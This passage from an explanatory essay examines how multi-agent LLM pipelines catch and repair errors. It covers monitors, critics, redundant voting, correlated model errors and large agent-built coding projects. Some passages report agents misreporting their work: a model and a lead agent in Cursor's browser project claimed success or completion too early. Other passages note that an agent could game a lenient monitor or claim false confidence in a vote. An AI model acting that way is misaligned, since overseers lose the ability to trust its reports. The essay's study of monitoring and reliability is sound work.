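The grounded inspector's scores are close to those of one direct call, which solved 100, 98, 93 and 62 problems. The inspector may have repaired the error by solving the problem again, possibly without finding the mistake. That works well for a short arithmetic problem, but redoing work that took many agents several days would take a lot of time and compute, and an inspector can't redo work that no single agent could have done. It would have to check parts of such work against the evidence, which this experiment didn't test.

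### Repair and harm in a traced pipeline

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, by Amine Barrak, tracks mistakes that agents make by themselves rather than errors planted by an experimenter. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with access to that answer, and a critic reviews both. All three see the question, so the executor and critic can check earlier answers against it.

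Barrak counted repairs and harms by comparing each stage's answer with the correct one. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model that Barrak calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet when describing the models and Claude Sonnet 4 in the tables.

| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |
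| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |

These percentages look very low, but they appear to be repairs as a share of all questions, including those the previous agent had answered correctly. They are not shares of the errors received. They also seem to come only from AGIEval, a collection of exam questions and one of the three tests, although the paper describes them as totals for all experiments. For example, Claude's 10.01% matches 79 repairs among the 789 AGIEval questions it handled as executor.

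The paper also gives the planners' error rates, which allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong answers each executor repaired. As executor on AGIEval, Claude received about 161 wrong answers and repaired about half of them. Gemini repaired about 14% of those it received, and GPT-4o about 8%. Claude may be better at this role, but it also had an easier set of errors to review. About three quarters of the errors that reached GPT-4o came from another GPT-4o agent, while only about a fifth of those that reached Claude came from Claude. If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, this alone would lower GPT-4o's rate.

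The same problem affects Barrak's advice to use GPT-4o as the critic because it made the largest share of repairs. In one arrangement it followed two other GPT-4o agents, which left it many errors to fix. When the critic followed two Gemini agents, final accuracy on AGIEval was 92.4% with GPT-4o as the critic and 93.5% with Gemini.

The largest gains in the study came from structured handoffs, where every agent's answer had to pass a format check before the next agent received it. On PythonIO, a set of programming questions, three Claude agents in a row scored 61.4% with simple handoffs and 97.6% with structured ones. Later agents can have contributed very little to this gain, because the first agent, the planner, already answered about 96% of the questions correctly in the structured pipelines. Claude alone, outside the pipeline, had scored 53.5%, so something in the structured set-up, perhaps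 the instructions or the required answer format, must have prevented mistakes in the first answer.

The best single model also did nearly as well as the best structured pipeline, which consisted of three Gemini agents.

| Test | Gemini alone | Three Gemini agents | Gemini first, GPT-4o last | GPT-4o first, Gemini last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 92.4% | 93.5% | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| PythonIO | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
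| LogiQA | 84.5% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 80.6% |

Adding two agents raised the number of correct answers by three out of 263 on AGIEval and by two out of 283 on LogiQA, a test of formal logic, but did not raise it on PythonIO. According to Barrak, structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as simple single-model runs and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

The last two columns compare prevention and repair fairly directly. Both pipelines used the same three models with Claude in the middle, but one started with the strongest model and the other ended with it. Starting with the strongest model did better by four questions on AGIEval and nine on LogiQA, and made no difference on PythonIO. Neither order beat Gemini alone. The differences are small, and a strong critic can always answer a multiple-choice question afresh, but the results don't suggest that a good model is more useful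 at the end of a pipeline than at the beginning.

### Monitoring while the work continues

A reviewer can check work without holding up the pipeline. In COCO, a system by Liang and colleagues, a monitoring model checks an agent's output while the next agents are already using it. COCO saves snapshots as it runs, and if the monitor finds a fault, it reruns the faulty step.

1. The monitor writes a diagnosis that names the type of error and suggests a correction.
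2. The system goes back to its snapshot of the faulty agent and adds the diagnosis and the failed output to the agent's instructions. It also varies the wording, to steer the agent away from the same line of reasoning.
3. The agent considers whether the criticism is justified and produces a new output.
4. The monitor judges the new output, and the exchange continues until it accepts one.

The arrangement avoids delay when the work is good, but when it isn't, whatever the later agents did before the fault was found is wasted. On hard arithmetic problems, a workflow running on Qwen3-8B took 15.6 seconds on average, compared with 15.0 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B as the monitor and 22.7 seconds with Qwen3-8B monitoring itself.

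The tests offer a little more evidence on whether a monitor should be stronger than the agent it checks or just different from it. Qwen3's average score on four tests rose from 69.9% to 74.4% when Llama, a weaker model from another family, monitored it, and to 74.2% when it monitored itself. Llama's difference from Qwen3 may have made up for its weakness, but a gap of 0.2 points can't establish this.

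Part of the improvement again came from recovering accuracy that the workflow had lost. On the hard arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B scored 68.1% alone, 64.0% in the workflow without COCO, and 69.9% with COCO and Llama as the monitor. The last score is almost six points higher than the workflow's without COCO, but less than two points higher than the model's alone. Llama did improve in the workflow, scoring 36.7% alone, 56.5% in the workflow without COCO, and 60.2% with COCO and Qwen3 as the monitor.

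Liang and colleagues also switched parts of the system on and off, using the average of the arithmetic test and a programming test.

| Monitor reasons step by step | Agent reflects on the criticism | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 69.0% |
| No | Yes | 68.3% |
| Yes | No | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 72.2% |

Most of the gain came from letting the monitor reason before it judged. Without that step, reflection slightly lowered the score. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the failed output in the agent's instructions, which they think can confuse an agent that has no structured way to process the old error. They give no margin of error for the drop.

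They also offer a proof that the monitor will eventually accept an output. It assumes that an acceptable answer always exists, that the agent has some chance of producing it, and that every criticism makes the next attempt more likely to pass. The proof doesn't show that the accepted output is correct, and it applies equally to an agent that has learned only to satisfy a lenient monitor.

Monitored workflows got better final scores in COCO's tests, but Liang and colleagues do not report how many faults the monitor found, how many were repaired, or how often it sent back good work. The limits they list include subtle systematic errors that the monitor misses and cases in which several agents fail at once.

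### Finding the stage to repair

COCO's monitors were useful partly because Liang and colleagues had put them in the right places, which they chose by hand after studying the typical errors in each workflow. In the arithmetic workflow, they put the monitor on the step that extracts numbers from the problem. A team adding monitors to a new pipeline would first have to find out where its errors arise.

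When the final answer is wrong, Barrak uses a simple rule to assign responsibility. The critic is responsible if the executor had the right answer, and the executor is responsible if the planner had it right but the executor did not. All other failures are attributed to the planner. Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrepaired failures begin with the planner, but this result is partly due to the rule, since every question that none of the three models could answer also counts as a planner failure.

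The rule requires the correct answer, which a working pipeline doesn't have. Barrak suggests substitutes such as unit tests, consistency checks or an agent that verifies each stage. A substitute that misjudges one stage will direct the repair to the wrong stage. Even people find it hard to locate where an error began. Wang and colleagues traced many errors to an earlier step than the human annotators had.

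Research on automatically attributing failures relies mostly on logs of failed runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MAST taxonomy of failures, and *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to find the responsible agent and step. Bu and colleagues object that cataloguing failures identifies what broke but doesn't test whether changing the suspected cause changes the result. For a single failed run, a team could correct one stage's output, rerun the later stages and check whether the final answer is right. That takes more work than reading a log, and someone has to know what the stage should have produced.

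It is also sometimes better to change a stage other than the one that made the error. On AGIEval, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer as planner in about 40% of cases. The structured pipeline scored 77.2% with GPT-4o in all three roles, and 90.9% when Claude replaced it as executor and Gemini replaced it as critic. Barrak's rule would attribute most of the weaker pipeline's failures to the planner, but replacing the other two agents cut the number of failures by more than half.

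A team can make some repairs without finding the source of the error. Bu and colleagues knew where they had planted their error, so they could show the problem to the next stage. Showing it to all three later stages would have covered an error at any handoff, and it used 8% to 31% more tokens, depending on the model. If the supplier doesn't know which of its agents misreads units, it can attach the contract to every handoff.

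## Redundant agents and the errors they share

If one reviewer misses too many errors, a team can add more reviewers. Suppose three agents check each of the chemicals supplier's contract records, and each agent misses 30% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

But reviewers that run on similar models and read the same contract probably share some blind spots. The beta-factor model, which safety engineers use for duplicated equipment, takes this into account. It assumes that a share β of each reviewer's misses has a common cause that affects every reviewer at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n reviewers misses a share q of the errors, the chance that all of them miss an error is about

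βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q at 30% and β at 20%, the first term is 6% and the second is 0.24³, or 1.4%, so the three reviewers together miss about 7.4% of errors. Extra reviewers reduce only the second term, so adding them cannot bring the total below 6%.

| Reviewers | All misses independent | 10% have a common cause | 20% have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 10.3% | 11.8% |
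| 3 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Halving the common share for three reviewers helps more than adding seven reviewers.

The model assumes that all reviewers have the same miss rate, that a common cause always makes all of them miss an error and never just two, and that an error gets fixed if any one reviewer flags it. The formula is also slightly approximate. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, which takes the model from an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a version that keeps each reviewer's total miss rate at exactly 30% and gives 7.6%, with the same floor of 6%. The 20% is only an illustration, and a team would have to estimate its own value from how often its reviewers fail together on test cases.

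Letting any one reviewer raise the alarm also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently spoils 6% of correct records, the rate in the supplier's earlier test, three reviewers together spoil 16.9%. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to about 1%, but they miss 21.6% of the errors even if their misses are independent. A majority of three is therefore only a little better than one reviewer at catching errors, and its main benefit is spoiling fewer correct records.

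### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students had no contact with each other, and each program then ran on a million random inputs.

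*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the programs as individually extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems, quotes the original conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

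Programs can fail together even if their authors share no habits or training, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of these and on no others. Each program then fails on 5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25% of inputs, but they fail together on 2.5%.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

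Majority voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a majority of three failed on an average of 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their average rate, a trio would have failed on an average of less than one of the million inputs.

This compares a trio with an average program, but a team paying for only one program would try to pick the best. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes that comparison, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting gained less than half of what it would have if the programs had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. Programs by different models shared fewer failures than programs by the same model. Changing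 the programming language had a moderate effect, but changing the prompting strategy had almost none, so three copies of one model with differently worded instructions are unlikely to fail independently.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Several agents can fail on the same task, which is enough for a panel of reviewers to miss a mistake. They can also give the same wrong answer, which matters in voting because identical wrong answers can win, while different ones split the vote.

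*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing every reviewing agent with a more accurate model may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the agents more likely to share those that remain.

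*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement than the earlier study. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The two studies used different questions, so their figures don't show a trend. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a vote count doesn't show which model is right.

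Mixing model families helps a little. In the first collection of Kim, Garg and colleagues, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies and 62% if they came from the same one. In the second collection, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more.

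Another way to express this is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studied models that interpret images, uses a formula from survey statistics. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ between their results, their effective number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If five models from one family make errors with a correlation of 0.9, they are worth about 1.1 independent votes, but a simple count gives them five. *Hidden Clones* therefore takes a vote within each family and then a vote among the families. This method works best when the families differ in size, and it requires each family to be right more often than wrong.

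*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent votes when judging how one sentence relates to another. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. By the formula above, 2.2 votes from nine judges correspond to a correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

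Agents can also become more alike by reading each other's answers. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models converged almost completely on earlier agents' answers and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. Reviewing agents should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

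### A million steps without an error

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab, shows how much redundancy can achieve when errors are mostly independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

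1. Each agent makes a single move. It receives the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position.
2. For every move, the system collects answers from copies of the same model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
3. It discards any response that is too long or has the wrong format, and asks again.

Suppose each copy is right with probability p, and all wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

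1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each copy errs 1% of the time, adding one vote to the required lead divides the odds of a wrong decision by 99. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing the whole task without an error.

| Steps in the task | Copies err 0.1% of the time | Copies err 1% of the time | Copies err 10% of the time |
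|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 million | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 billion | 4 | 6 | 11 |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1). At a 1% error rate, a million-step task needs about 4.1 votes per step and a billion-step task about 6.1, so the billion-step task needs about 1,500 times as many votes in total.

The steps have to be tiny because voting requires agents to give matching answers. With a 1% error rate per move, an agent gets 100 moves all right 37% of the time, and 1,000 moves almost never. The computation needed to collect enough matching answers rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

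MAKER solved the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, an older model without extended reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they made no mistakes and needed no voting. For this task, correcting a cheap model's errors cost less than preventing them with a better model. A cheap model is not always the better choice, though, because the method works only if p is above one half, and a higher p reduces the number of votes needed.

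Errors were not fully independent even here. In an early test, GPT-4.1 mini ran twice on 10,000 sampled steps and never got the same step wrong both times. But with an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to reveal rare shared ones. Unless the system discarded suspect responses, the first two votes in the full run were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to roughly one in ten when responses exceeded about 700 tokens, so length was a useful warning sign. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

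The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out a plan. Each agent needs to know only the position of the disks and the previous move. Votes are easy to count because two answers either match exactly or don't, and the steps are all about equally hard. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate before choosing k. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models can carry out a very long task.

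A contract offers fewer of these advantages. Suppose an ambiguous abbreviation makes a model read pounds as kilograms 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three votes then gives the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. In this case, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. One such step would probably ruin a million-step task. Meyerson and colleagues list better ways of making errors independent, such as rewording the prompt, as future work.

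### Errors that arrive from upstream

MAKER votes on every move before the next agent receives it. Many pipelines add copies of an agent only at the last stage, where they can't correct a mistake that they all receive. In the beta-factor model, an upstream error is a common cause with β at 100%. If an earlier agent opens the wrong document in 5% of cases, a panel that can see only that document will be right at most about 95% of the time, however many members it has. Bu and colleagues' blind reviewer failed for the same reason.

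*More Agents, More Reliable?* argues this point from the pipeline's structure but doesn't measure it. In its experiment, an agent read chemical hazard statements from official web pages, and every copy of the agent received the same saved page. Three models read the pages for nine substances, ten times each. GPT-5 mini made no errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 times, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a very small open-weight model, failed 30 times. A majority vote failed once, after a lost call to Gemini left only two models, which then had to agree.

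Voting masked 36 of the 37 individual failures, but GPT-5 mini alone would have done at least as well. With only nine substances, the experiment can't establish which is more reliable. It does show why a vote should be compared with the best single model rather than an average one, since a team that decides against redundancy would presumably use its best.

The component that counts the votes can also fail, as in von Neumann's machines. *More Agents, More Reliable?* calculates that a vote-counter that fails on 5% of inputs would largely cancel the vote's advantage over Gemini, the middle model. The supplier would benefit more from three agents that read the contract separately than from three that calculate a price from the same record, as long as the step that compares their readings is reliable.

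### What "17 times more errors" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central coordination limits this to a factor of 4.4. These figures do not compare how often the systems fail, so they are weaker evidence for review than they seem.

The study, by researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It defines two kinds of error amplification. The task-level factor is the failure rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent. The trace-level factor estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the execution logs. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

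| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column follows from the average success rates. (The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for its task-level factor.) A 17-fold rise in the failure rate would be impossible here, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem that caps the ratio of failure probabilities at the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues used at most nine agents.

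The figures also do not measure how well voting corrects errors, because the system joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. It therefore had no way to correct an error. Kim, Gu and colleagues found no significant overall effect of trace-level amplification on performance after accounting for other features of the systems, such as efficiency.

In the same study, arrangements in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. But the effect on completed tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. A central coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate questions. On a planning game in which each move depended on the last, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. The arrangement with a central coordinator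 also had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as a single agent.

Mixing models brought little benefit. Among 13 mixed groups on a web-browsing task, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up only of the strong model. Groups that debated as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their strongest member.

### Voting with faulty agents

In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine fault may send any message, including different falsehoods to different recipients. Classical methods can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the components are faulty, or at most two out of seven. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents can tolerate six faulty agents out of seven.

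In their method, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers estimates it from the model's internal activity. With the classifier and all agents connected to each other, the number of agents with the right answer rose from one to all seven.

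The result doesn't overturn the classical limit, because the experiment made the problem easier. Its "faulty" agents were weaker models that answered badly, not agents that lied to the others. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. The group succeeded because it had a way to recognise the one good answer, which a plain majority vote would have rejected. When the agents stated their own confidence on a safety task, the group chose the right answer for only 20% to 40% of the questions. A deceptive agent could also claim to be certain.

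## Builders' reports on large coding systems

Most of the experiments so far gave a few agents short tasks. In 2026, engineers at Cursor, OpenAI and Bun described much larger systems, in which agents wrote or translated whole software products over days or months. All three systems let agents make errors and repaired them afterwards, so they are practical examples of the third version of the claim. But each engineer works for a company that sells AI models or coding tools (Bun belongs to Anthropic), and none of them built the same product twice with different rules for handling errors. The figures below come from the builders unless an outsider is named.

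### Cursor's browser

Lin wanted to see how far he could push current models, and chose to build a web browser, called FastRender, because a browser has many complicated parts that must work together. Cursor never intended outsiders to use FastRender. His first attempt used Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of the work and repeatedly reported success far too early. He later switched to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and ran many agents at once.

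Several arrangements failed before one worked. Agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file and blocked each other so much that 20 of them did the work of one to three. They also chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. The next version had a planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge, but it could go no faster than its slowest worker. Agents on the wrong track sometimes couldn't change course until the next round. A third version gave one lead agent too many jobs at once, including planning, editing code, and reviewing and merging the workers' changes. The agent claimed to be finished when it wasn't.

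In the final design, a root planner divides the user's instructions into tasks but writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the project's code repository and has no contact with other workers. It then reports to the planner that set the task, noting any concerns and departures from the plan. If the report reveals a problem, the planner can set a new task to fix it.

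No agent in this design is assigned to approve work. The third version already had no judge. The integrator, which merged work and had held up hundreds of workers, was meant to check quality in the context of the whole project and keep workers from interfering with each other. Lin removed it after changes to its instructions didn't relieve the bottleneck.

Lin named three other sources of evidence of errors in an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The first was the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run and fails if the code contains certain kinds of error. The repository also contained the official web standards, and the agents compared screenshots of rendered pages with reference images.

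### Why full correctness stalled the system

At first, the code had to be completely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes), so a single typo could stop the whole system. Many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way.

This matters more for a thousand agents than for a small team. Suppose one commit in a hundred breaks the shared code, and everyone has to wait five minutes for the fix. A system that can make 1,000 commits an hour would stop for five minutes after every six minutes of work, cutting its output to about 545 commits an hour. With the same error rate and repair time, a team that makes 20 commits a day would lose only five minutes in a five-day week.

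Lin therefore allowed some errors into the shared code and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterward. He reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant", like the steady backlog in the earlier model, although the code was perhaps rarely free of errors. In the interview with Willison, he gave the examples of changed interfaces and syntax errors, which he said agents fixed after a few commits.

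He published no error counts, so readers can't tell how many errors there were or whether the number stayed level. His examples are errors that a compiler can find, so he might not have counted a page that compiles but puts its text in the wrong place.

The published figures measure activity. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. The project had nearly 30,000 commits in total when they spoke, so the average for that week was at most about 180 an hour. A commit that corrects a typo counts as much as one that adds a feature, and a system that made more errors would also make more commits to fix them.

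Lin suggests that such a system still needs a "green" branch, a separate version of the code that is known to work. An agent would regularly copy the current code and make a quick round of fixes before release. He presents this as a possible conclusion from the experiment and gives no results for it.

His best evidence of repair comes from a later run, in which agents split one large block of code into many packages. The split left the repository badly broken, but within a few days the agents had it close to working again. This was a single run, and he doesn't report how many errors there were at the start or the end.

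### What outsiders found in the browser's code

Cursor had made the browser's code public in January, when it first announced the project, and people soon tried to run it. The blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the compiler stopped with 34 errors. On the discussion site Hacker News, the same blogger, posting as embedding-shape, said they had run the compiler's check on each of the last 100 commits and every one had failed.

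This is consistent with a constant error rate. If every commit adds one error and every error lasts for five commits, the code always contains five errors and never compiles, even though agents fix each error quickly. But the policy has two drawbacks. A program that doesn't compile can't run its tests, so errors the compiler finds can hide others that it doesn't. Outsiders also have no working version to judge. The 34 errors are the closest thing to a published count, but they describe one moment, and one mistake can produce several error messages.

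Lin (wilsonzlin) replied on Hacker News that the build errors had been resolved and that the automated check that had been failing was not a standard one. Another user asked whether an agent or a person had made the fix, which is unclear from the thread. Someone found a commit involving Cursor's agent, while embedding-shape pointed to changing user names in the project's history as a sign that people had intervened.

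By 19 January the browser worked. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed the new build instructions on a Mac and opened Google's home page and his own website. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. So the code was close enough to working that a few days of fixes sufficed, as the proposed clean-up pass assumes. But if people made the important fixes, this is weak evidence of what the agents could have done alone.

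Design faults may be harder to repair. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, placing it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. A change would take about four times as long as in code with a score of 4. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5, partly because its components depend heavily on each other, so a change in one is more likely to cause problems in another. The company sells the tool that produced these scores, and it didn't test whether such code slows agents as much as it slows people. If it does, each repair would take longer and create more new defects as the code grows.

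A Hacker News user who claimed expertise in browsers made a similar criticism in reply to Lin (wilsonzlin), saying that the part that decides when to redraw a page didn't follow the web standards and that the design could never support a real browser engine. Lin writes that an early version ended up with an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, and he blames his instructions. The agents repaired deviations from their plan, but the plan came from Lin, and he had to change it for a later run.

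### OpenAI's internal product

Users of the product that Lopopolo describes include hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers. The work started in late August 2025 with an empty repository. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which at first ran on GPT-5. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents, which merged about 1,500 changes in that time, or roughly ten a day. Cursor's system at its peak made about 1,500 commits in an hour and a half, though a merged change is usually larger than a commit.

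Each change goes through a review loop.

1. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code.
2. Codex reviews its own change and asks other agents for further reviews.
3. It answers their comments and revises the change.
4. The loop repeats until all the agent reviewers are satisfied.

A person may also review the change but doesn't have to. The stopping rule depends entirely on the reviewers' judgement, so if they overlook a fault, the loop ends with it still there. Agents built on the same models may well overlook the same faults. Lopopolo doesn't report how many rounds a change needs, how many errors the reviewers catch, or how often a revision breaks something that worked.

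The agents also have evidence besides each other's opinions. The team enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and performance data. An agent can reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix, and record a second video showing that the bug is gone. The review is therefore based on how the product behaves, at least for faults that show up when someone uses it.

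Checking some rules doesn't require an agent's judgement. Codex wrote several linters for this project, which are programs that check source code against fixed rules without running it. They enforce naming rules, file size limits and restrictions on which parts of the program may depend on which others. An agent that breaks a rule immediately gets an error message with instructions for fixing it. The vendors' rejections in the *SilentProbe* tests included no such instructions.

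Few checks can block a merge, and the team often deals with intermittent test failures in a later run. This keeps work moving, but an intermittent failure can be a sign of a real fault. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, a single rerun has a 70% chance of missing it.

Lopopolo defends this by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Agents can write changes much faster than people can review them, so a change that waits for a person takes up people's time, the team's scarcest resource, while a correction takes another agent run. He warns that "this would be irresponsible in a low-throughput environment." In the calculation above, a team with 20 commits a day loses only five minutes a week by stopping to fix errors, so it would gain almost nothing by letting them through.

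His argument doesn't cover the harm an error does while the faulty code is in use. The product was an internal beta, and its users presumably put up with some faults. A bank that released payment software on the same terms could correct an error just as easily, but would also have to recover any money lost.

### Cleaning up before bad patterns spread

The background agents that replaced the team's Friday clean-ups work from a set of "golden principles" in the repository, such as using shared helper code instead of writing a new version each time and checking the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. The agents also update a quality grade for each part of the product. A person can review most of their corrections in under a minute, and these then merge automatically. Another agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

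The sweeps have to be frequent because Codex copies bad code that is already in the repository. Lopopolo compares this technical debt to a high-interest loan. If agents copied each instance of a bad pattern once a week, one instance would become two after a week and 16 after four weeks, so a monthly clean-up would have to repair 16 places, while a weekly one would have to repair two.

He doesn't claim that the approach will hold up indefinitely, and the team doesn't know how the structure of a product written entirely by agents will develop over years. He also warns against assuming that agents could do the same on a project without a similar investment in tools. The code isn't public, so outsiders haven't been able to check this product as Willison and the others checked Cursor's. He estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no comparison supports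 that estimate.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers themselves have to make sure that a program releases each piece of memory exactly once. Memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes, and Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, mostly using a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

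Unlike the other projects, his had a working program for the agents to reproduce and a test suite that showed where their version behaved differently. The suite was written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could check the Rust version without changes. On one system, it made almost 1.4 million individual checks in more than 60,000 tests.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each data field in the program had to last, and two reviewing agents checked each difficult case. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

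At the peak, 64 agents worked in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote or repaired code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied their suggestions. The reviewers saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, because Sumner thinks an agent that has written code tends to favor accepting it. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct mistakes more readily when the mistakes appear to be someone else's. The reviewers of the translation compared the new file with the Zig original, so they were not blind in the sense of Bu and colleagues' experiment.

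One mistake they caught was in new code that compiled without errors. To close a connection, the code passed it to another library, which would close it a moment later, but the code freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then tried to free it again.

When the agents had translated every file, nothing worked yet. The repairs then proceeded in phases, each with its own source of errors.

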